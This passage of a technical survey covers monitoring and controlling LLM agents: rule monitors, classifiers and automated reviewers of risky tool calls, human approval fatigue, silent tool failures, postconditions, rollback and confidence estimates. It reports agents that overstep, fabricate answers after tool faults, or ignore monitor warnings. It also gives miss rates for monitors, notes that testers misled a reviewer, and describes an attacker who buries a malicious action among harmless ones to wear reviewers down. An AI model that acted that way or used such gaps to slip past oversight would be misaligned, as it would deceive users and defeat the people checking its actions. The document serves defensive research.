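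Strict mode also blocks harmless calls that the plan doesn't include, such as looking up a second reservation at the customer's request. The more permissive guided mode gives the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps but lets it choose any tool. A monitor checks each call against the formulas and blocks those that violate them.

Across 207 tasks and four models, agents with Soteria broke none of the rules. This was nearly guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations, and the researchers corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The effect on task success is more informative. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 88%.

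Most of the airline gain came from the monitor. With a verified plan and no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, but it completed only 38% of all tasks within the rules. With the monitor blocking calls, it still completed 62% of tasks, all within the rules.

In retail, Opus 4.6 went from 46.5% to 90.4%, although rule violations had lowered its score by only 7 points. The rest of the gain probably comes from the plan's guidance, including a library of ready-made procedures for standard requests that the other systems didn't have. This would explain why Soteria helped in the same retail domain where plain gates did not. With Soteria, Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail, because the planner writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

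### Classifiers that judge risk

Some policies can't be written as formulas because applying them requires interpreting the user's request. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository may or may not mean to include the shared copies that colleagues use. Developers increasingly use a second model to interpret such requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later, also run immediately. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier with two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about the calls the first stage flagged.

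The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The check therefore still works if the agent writes no reasoning, but the classifier can't tell where the agent got a value. In the hotel example, it would see the request about Porto and the call to cancel 7741, but not the lookup that lists Porto as 7714. It would probably miss the error, which a simple database rule would catch with less compute.

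On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

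OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. When Codex needs to go outside those limits, it asks for approval, and a separate reviewer agent can answer in place of a person. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex has to find a materially safer route or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. OpenAI warns that testers managed to mislead the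 reviewer, and that the reviewer never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Running the command before approving it

None of these classifiers would reliably catch the destructive "make clean", because the danger is in another file. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, runs a command first and checks its effects afterwards. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files the command read or changed and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

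In one recorded case, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and then tried to open an external connection, so Caper blocked it.

The researchers created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command. Caper let the harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, and blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. These tasks target the specific weakness that Caper addresses. The gap was smaller on SABER, a broader benchmark built by other researchers, where Caper let harm through 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems.

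Like a checkpoint, Caper's snapshot doesn't cover outside systems, so a hotel cancellation can't be tested first unless the hotel provides a test copy of its booking system. When a call can't be tested first, the decision still depends on its arguments, the rules and a person's judgment.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual actions.

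A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of actions are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of actions, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99%. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them actions known to be bad, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

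The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. Having an equally attentive person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point.

The company was evaluating its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work, but this doesn't easily explain such a large gap. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

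Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover every command that starts with "python", which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI.

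In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, with some reports falling into both groups. In a typical uninformative prompt, the user sees a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. People rarely publish a report when a prompt prevents an accident, so these reports show ways that review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

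Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The reason isn't clear from the survey, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

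One alternative is to ask the user to review the effects of an agent's commands rather than the commands themselves. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them together. It interrupts the run only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a private key. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

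### When to ask

People can also review a run at intervals. Checking after every step takes a lot of time, but a single check at the end may uncover an early mistake that spoiled everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and repeatedly saw them confirm whether the result looked right, search for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redid the rest.

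Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If pₖ is the chance that the agent gets step k right, the expected time the person still has to spend is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σₘ Fₘ·[Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m−1)]

- C is the time needed to confirm the result at step j.
- P is the chance that steps i+1 to j are all correct, pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ.
- Fₘ is the chance that the first error occurs at step m, pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ). The sum runs over m from i+1 to j.
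- Dₘ, Kₘ and Rₘ are the times needed to find that error, correct it, and redo steps m to j.
- V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k.

A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the j that makes T smallest. Earlier checks are better when the agent is less reliable or when redoing steps takes longer. In the researchers' shopping task, the agent had eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so only about a third of runs would contain no error.

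In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average when they checked at the times the model chose, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The intermediate checks were preferred by 81% of participants. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

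Every run in that comparison contained a planted error. In a run without an error, an intermediate check can only add time, so the average saving in practice would be smaller, particularly with a reliable agent. The experiment also didn't test checking after every step, which is closer to how permission prompts work.

The formula counts only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo any step. This holds for adding items to a shopping cart but not for sending a refund to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The hotel agent could then look up bookings and draft messages without a check, but would need one before each refund above a certain amount.

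### How much review people can handle

Asking more often can make a system less safe if the reviewer gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and a simulated reviewer judged those above a threshold. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

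With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Under these assumptions, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64%, the best share to send, let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share rose to 72%.

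No human took part in Turan's study, and the pattern follows from its assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but even early on they refused only 17% of dangerous commands, below the lowest level that Turan's reviewer reaches. Fatigue may be the smaller part of the problem, because most of the testers were already approving dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired.

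Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

The staffing needed for human review is easy to estimate. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and sends 10% of the calls to a person who needs two minutes for each:

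50 × 20 × 0.10 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes of review per hour

This takes more than three full-time reviewers working without breaks. If the company hires four, each gets 25 requests an hour and passes 50 prompts after two hours. At 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands.

At the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot, 72 of the 1,000 hourly calls would leave the sandbox, and reviewing them would still take more than two people. If an automated reviewer handled those calls first, a person would get about one question every three hours and could give it proper attention. But that person would never see the dangerous calls the automated reviewer wrongly approved, which only a check after the action could reveal.

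## Tool results and the state of the world

After a call has run, a supervisor can first check the result that the tool returned. Suppose the hotel agent asks to cancel booking 7714. If the tool returns "booking system unavailable", that is an explicit error, which both the agent and a monitor can see. If the tool returns "ok" but the booking still stands, that is a silent tool failure. The trace looks the same as it would after a real cancellation, so the agent issues the refund and tells the customer that everything is done.

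Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents react to deliberately caused tool faults. They built 30 tasks around real files, databases and a local web server, and tested four agents in 2,100 runs, each with one of nine faults. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents reported a problem or gave no result in 78.1% of runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the result contained nothing that the fault could change.

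In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agents repeated the tool call at most once. DeepSeek-V4, the most careful of the four, gave false answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that, among other things, checks whether the figures in the agent's answer appear in any tool output, and recomputes totals from the rows the agent retrieved. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. But these checks compare the agent's answer with the harness's record, which may be wrong. If the agent retrieved only half a table, the recomputed total will match its wrong total. If the error reaches the closing message, the result is a false success, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. Checks at the end of a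 task can still catch the error, but by then the agent may have based many later steps on it.

### Where silent failures arise

Most tools pass the agent's call to an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Web APIs return the status code 200, "OK", when they have handled a request. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes "soft failures", in which the API returns 200 but the call did not work, and offers a hook that runs after the call and uses a language model to check the response for subtle errors. This check helps when the response text contains a sign of trouble, such as an error page in place of data.

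A tool result often contains no sign of an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count of all their records, which in one case was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of the 14 databases that could be tested returned fewer records and no error. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. An agent can easily send such a request if the documentation it reads is slightly out of date.

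The response to a correct request can also lose information before it reaches the agent. A wrapper usually sits between the agent and the API, translating the agent's call into an API request and the response into something the agent can read. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases covering 15 databases, and traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, the API for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops that field, so the agent can't tell that it exists. The agent generally reported explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't report silent ones.

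The researchers wrote the test cases around failures they already suspected, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Some cases also count a missing API feature as a failure, which is a looser standard than a false "ok". The share of failures that arose in wrappers is still a reason for the harness to log the API's raw response as well as the version the agent reads.

### Contracts on a single result

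A contract is a rule about what a tool's result should look like. The simplest contracts fix a type or a range: a refund amount is a number, and it is greater than zero. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, generate contracts automatically from fault-free runs. Their program accepts a rule only if it held in every example and there were enough examples. Besides types, it looks for these patterns:

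- Positive value: a number was above zero in at least three examples.
- Echo: the result repeats an argument of the call, such as the booking number.
- Category: a field such as "status" takes at most eight different values.
- Linear relation: one number always equals another times a constant, plus a constant.
- Date order: one date never falls after another, such as check-in and check-out.

If the hotel tool cancelled booking 7741 and returned that number, the echo contract would catch the error. If the tool returned only "ok" without cancelling the booking, none of the contracts would catch it.

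When a result breaks a contract, the harness passes it on unchanged and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could help. The agent may ignore the note. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows with planted faults, four models completed 28.1% of runs with these notes and 10.9% without them. On the retail part of τ-bench, completions rose by 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. The first model's whole gain came from runs where the fault put an impossible order status into the result. It completed 20 of those 50 runs with the notes and 6 without them. When the fault made the payment totals inconsistent, it completed 35 of 50 either way.

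The useful part of the note was the list of other tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list, the agents did no better than they did with no note at all, and restoring it added 11.4 points. Describing the broken rule in detail made no measurable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Contracts detected 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of correct results. They caught about 46% of another set of faults, modelled on real incidents by someone who didn't know which contracts the program could generate. In that set, they caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

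### Identities that a correct interface must satisfy

A wrong count is usually a positive whole number, just like a right one, so contracts rarely catch it. Dip and colleagues test counts by sending the API extra queries whose answers must agree with each other. Let N be the count that the API returns, C the condition under test, and G the other conditions in the query. Every record that meets G either meets C or doesn't, so

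N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

Suppose the travel company has 400 bookings, 30 of them in Porto. A correct API returns 30 for Porto, 370 for everywhere else and 400 for all bookings. If the API ignores the city filter, it returns 400 for all three queries, so the counts for Porto and everywhere else add up to 800 instead of 400. The harness runs this test for each condition in the query. For lists, it checks that each record meets the filter, that no record appears twice, and that the length matches the reported total. If the API publishes its parameters, the harness can reject a misnamed filter before sending the request.

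In SilentGuard, the researchers' system, the harness withholds any count that fails this test twice. To compare this with milder responses, the researchers had agents count records in a catalogue whose server returned wrong counts with a 200 status code. The fault repeated on every call, so retrying didn't help. The table shows the percentage of faulty runs in which the agent reported a wrong count.

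| Harness's response to a failed count | Seven open models, mean | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no test) | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warn, and permit the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withhold the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Of the open models' wrong answers after a warning, 40% mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Sol usually acted on the warning, but the other two frontier models usually did not. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will stop using a result because a monitor has flagged it.

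Withholding prevents wrong answers but seldom leads to right ones. Under faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other answers became "cannot be determined". Their accuracy on tasks without a fault stayed at 84.9%. In a further experiment, the harness repaired failed counts by recounting in another way, but on six new types of fault it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

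On the same new faults, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The remaining errors came from faults that keep the identity true. For example, if the API counts bookings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as bookings in Porto, it might return 35 for Porto and 365 for everywhere else, which still add up to 400. The identity can also fail when nothing is wrong, such as when a booking has no city recorded or someone adds a booking between two queries.

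SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% on nine real research APIs with one filter name wrong in the documentation. Checking only the parameter names did just as well, at 21.0%, so this simpler check is the one to try first where the API publishes a list of those names.

These results seem to conflict with those of Panthi and Abdelfattah, whose agents benefited from notes they were free to ignore. The difference is probably that ToolMaze's agents often had another tool to use, while the catalogue agents could only give the suspect number or admit that they had none. If so, a warning is enough when the agent has a usable alternative, but otherwise the harness should withhold the value.

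### Reading back what was written

For the hotel agent, the main question is whether its changes took effect. The obvious check is read-back, which here means looking up booking 7714 after the cancellation to see whether its status is "cancelled". Dip and colleagues list this check for writes but did not test it. A lookup in the travel company's own system also doesn't show whether the hotel has released the room.

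Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, which carries the tool's reply, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. The two can disagree in either direction. The researchers study four cases, which in the hotel example would look like this:

- Timeout after dispatch: the payment processor sends the $240, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees an error.
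- Delayed visibility: the refund has gone through, but the copy of the database that the agent reads doesn't show it yet.
- Partial success: the processor creates a refund record but leaves the amount empty.
- Stale conflict: a colleague changes the booking after the agent has looked it up, so the agent's request fails.

A postcondition states what must be true afterwards if the action worked. It has to cover every part of the effect, because a check that only looks for a refund record would pass the one with no amount. For the refund, a complete postcondition might be:

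exactly one refund exists for booking 7714, and its amount is $240, and its status is "paid"

A verifier reads the relevant system and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because a refund made at noon may not appear in the database until 12:05. A verifier that could return only true or false would return "false" at 12:01, and the harness would send another $240. When a verifier returns "unknown", the harness waits and runs it again. Someone who knows the payment system has to decide how long a missing refund stays "unknown" before it becomes "false".

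Mansoor and colleagues' harness runs the verifier when a call returns an ambiguous error, and repeats the call only if the verifier returns "false". The repeated call carries the same idempotency key, a code computed from the agent, the action, its arguments and the approximate time. A payment system that supports such keys carries out only one request per key. But if the agent itself requests the same refund again much later, the time part of the key is different, and the system treats it as a new request.

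They tested this in a simulator on two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a repeated side effect fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. That task was supposed to include exactly one welcome message, but 20% of the successful runs repeated some side effect, so a run must be able to count as a success despite some repetition.

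The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the prompt told the baseline agent to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs with one small model. In a separate test, verifying without retrying did at least as well as verifying and then retrying, with about 80% success compared with 72%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from verifying.

The published procedure has two gaps. It accepts a success response without running the verifier, so it would miss the cancellation tool's false "ok". If the answer is still "unknown" when the attempts run out, it reports a failure, which could lead the agent or a person to issue the refund again. A safer version would also verify consequential actions after a success response, and would pass an unresolved "unknown" to a person.

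### Expected and observed effects over many steps

Checking actions against their expected effects is an old idea in robotics. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a planning program developed for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS represented each action by the facts it required, the facts it would make true and the facts it would make false. A companion program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. For each point in a plan, it worked out which facts had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before each action, it looked for the latest point whose facts were all true and continued from there. Shakey could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary, as the hotel agent should skip the refund step when the booking system has already issued the refund.

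In 1998 Giuseppe De Giacomo, Ray Reiter and Mikhail Soutchanski formalized this kind of execution monitoring in general logical terms. After each action, their monitor checks whether something unexpected has changed the world. If so, it checks whether the rest of the robot's program would still succeed, and looks for repairs only if it wouldn't.

Unlike these systems, an ordinary LLM agent has no explicit list of the facts it expects, but some newer designs make the agent write down its picture of the task. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates Android phones and keeps a "global belief state", a set of hypotheses about the phone, including facts that the current screen doesn't show. The agent compares these hypotheses with each new screen, and if they conflict, it marks the outdated beliefs as invalid and switches to recovery.

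In AgentProg's example, an agent is filling in a form for a new contact, and its belief state lists the name and email fields as complete. Then the app crashes to the home screen. An agent without a belief state might continue as if the last step had worked and try to tap a "Save" button that is no longer there. AgentProg's agent records that the form is lost, reopens the app and enters the details again.

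Removing the belief state reduced AgentProg's success rate from 78.0% to 53.9% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. On 19 longer tasks, the rate fell from 68.4% to 35.1%. The drop was larger on the longer tasks, as one would expect if mistaken beliefs accumulate, but 19 tasks is a small sample.

A written belief state is useful to a supervisor because a program can compare it with the real system as well as with the agent's observations. If the belief state lists Porto as cancelled but the booking database does not, the monitor can raise an alert before the refund. But the same model writes the hypotheses and interprets the screen, so it may make the same mistake in both, and a wrong belief will remain if no later screen contradicts it.

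### State differences, snapshots and rollback

A postcondition only covers the changes that someone expected. A state difference lists everything that changed between two readings of the same system, so it can also reveal unexpected changes. For the hotel run, it might look like this:

| Record | Before | After | Part of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto booking | Confirmed | Cancelled | Yes |
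| Refunds for Porto | None | $240 | Yes |
| Lisbon booking | Confirmed | Confirmed | Yes, it should stay |
| Customer's loyalty level | Gold | Silver | No |

Postconditions for the cancellation and the refund would both pass here. Only a comparison of the two readings shows that the customer also lost her gold status. In a busy system, though, other people make changes between the readings, and a simple comparison can't separate their changes from the agent's.

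*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for databases by having the harness rewrite each of the agent's requests. The rewritten request saves the affected data, makes the change, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction, so no other change can come in between. The harness can later use the saved data to undo the change.

Planarian is mainly meant for undoing changes. A snapshot covers the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox and the agent's position in its sequence of calls to outside services. To roll back, the harness first reverses the outside calls made after the snapshot, starting with the most recent, and then restores the sandbox. Restoring only the sandbox would leave it inconsistent with the outside services. For instance, if an agent had updated a customer database and written a report about it, the report would disappear but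 the updates would remain. On system and database administration tasks, Planarian added 1–3% to the completion time.

The prototype can reverse only calls to SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database in the meantime. It refuses requests it can't reverse. Under that rule, the hotel agent couldn't cancel a room, because the harness can't guarantee getting the room back. Rollback is therefore most useful for work inside a company's own systems.

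### When the agent's history no longer matches the world

Like Claude Code's file rollback, Planarian keeps reversed actions in the agent's history, but it also adds a description of the restored state. Deleting the failed steps would be tidier, but it would leave the agent working from a false history if their effects had not been reversed. A harness that summarises long conversations may delete them anyway.

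Pakhomov, Koul and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens in that case. They stopped agents partway through tasks, edited the history or the environment, and let another model continue. In their first experiment, the agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant in a weekly plan. The researchers left the wrong value in place and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 different versions of the history:

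- With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right.
- With an added note that named the error and gave the correct value, they got 66% right. A note of the same length with no useful content gave 51%.
- With a history rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value in the first place, they got 44% right.

Rewriting the history to contain the right answer did more harm than leaving it alone. The models may have treated the rewritten entry as finished work and not returned to it, but that doesn't fully explain the harm, because most of the loss fell on other entries. The benefit of the honest note depended on its giving the correct value, which a harness often won't have. In a separate test, a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect.

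The second experiment varied the environment as well, using simulated everyday apps. The researchers stopped the agent after it changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was actually present and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often the same two models then completed the task.

| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
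| History reports success | 49% | 28% |
| History reports failure | 38% | 45% |

The models succeeded more often when the history was accurate, even when the change had failed. They succeeded least often when the history recorded a change that hadn't been made, as happens after a silent tool failure. Recording a successful change as a failure leads to duplicates. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs when the history wrongly recorded a failure, compared with 4% when it correctly recorded a success.

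The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so part of the effect may come from its wording. The researchers also made all the edits themselves and didn't test a real summarising system. For now, the sensible rule for a harness is to remove an error from the agent's history only after checking that the error's effects are gone from the environment.

### Side effects that no tool reports

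All these checks depend on knowing where to look. *World of Workflows* (2026) is a benchmark built on ServiceNow, a business software system, with 55 active workflows and about 4,800 business rules that can make further changes automatically. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment is allowed, but it brings the employee's total above three, so a workflow lowers the employee's security clearance. That triggers a second workflow that removes any equipment requiring a higher clearance. If the tool's response covers only the assignment, the agent sees only a success. Reading the assignment back may also confirm it if the second workflow hasn't run yet.

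An agent can learn some of these hidden rules by experiment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a harness in which the agent predicts the effect of each call and another model records what the tool's response confirms. After a run, a model looks for changes that no response explains, proposes a rule that could have caused them, and tests the rule in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, the model first proposed that the system increases any cost that exceeds $10,000. Tests with smaller amounts showed that the system changes the cost whenever someone creates a record, whatever the amount.

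Across four models, 49 of the 54 rules learned in this way were fully correct, and the other five missed some of the conditions under which they apply. With GLM-5.3-Flash, agents completed 75% of the test tasks without breaking a policy, compared with 65% without the running record of the current state and 40% without the learned rules. There were only 20 test tasks, so the first difference is just two tasks, but the second is seven.

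This method needs a copy of the environment in which mistakes do no harm. It also detects a hidden effect only if the effect later shows up in something the agent reads or in the task's outcome. If the cancellation changes the customer's loyalty level and the agent never looks at it, comparing the agent's predictions with its observations will not reveal the change. Finding it would require a log kept by the systems the agent acts on.

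## Confidence estimates

Some actions are hard to check against the world state because no system holds the right answer or nobody has time to look. A confidence estimate, a number indicating how likely a run is to succeed, could help a supervisor decide which runs to check first.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the agent. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which tells the agent to reply with only the probability, from 0 to 1, that the current response or action is correct. Any model can give this kind of stated confidence.

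Token-level uncertainty comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to every candidate before it writes each token. If the hotel agent wrote "7714" with a probability of 0.99, it had no serious alternative, but at 0.5 it may nearly have written "7741". A program can average the written tokens' probabilities over a step or find the lowest. These probabilities measure how settled the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the task will succeed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, also note that most frontier models are available only through interfaces that don't disclose these probabilities.

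Other scores use the whole trace, for example by tracking how the token probabilities change from step to step. For single questions, researchers can ask a model the same question ten times and measure how often the answers agree. That rarely works for agents because they often can't repeat an action. The hotel agent, for example, can cancel the Porto booking only once.

### Calibration and ranking

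Suppose an agent gives each of ten runs a confidence of 0.8, and four of them succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and actual success. To compute it, one sorts the n runs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap in each group b, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in the group, n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − success rate in b|

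All ten runs fall into one group here, so the ECE is |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.4.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each run's confidence c and its outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The four successes contribute 0.04 each and the six failures 0.64 each, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. Lower is better for both measures. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same ten outcomes.

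| Confidence given to the ten runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for five runs (three succeed), 0.2 for five (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Rating every run 0.4 requires knowing only the base rate, the share of runs that succeed overall. It removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score, but a supervisor with time to inspect one run still has no reason to choose one over another. With the ratings in the last row, the supervisor would choose from the five runs rated 0.2, four of which failed.

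Recalibration corrects confidence scores after the agent has produced them. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve to runs with known outcomes and uses it to convert the agent's confidence into a success rate. AUROC stays the same if the curve preserves the order of the runs. A large fall in ECE may therefore mean only that the score now matches the base rate.

### Estimates before, during and after a run

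In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to software projects. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during the run, and after the patch was finished. The estimating agent could read the code but couldn't run it. In another variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate.

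| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC three quarters through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
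| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the run | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

After the run, all three models predicted success at least twice as often as it occurred. Seeing the patch didn't help them pick out the failures. Their AUROC was slightly higher before the run, though with 100 tasks the differences are well within chance. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the patch would need the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

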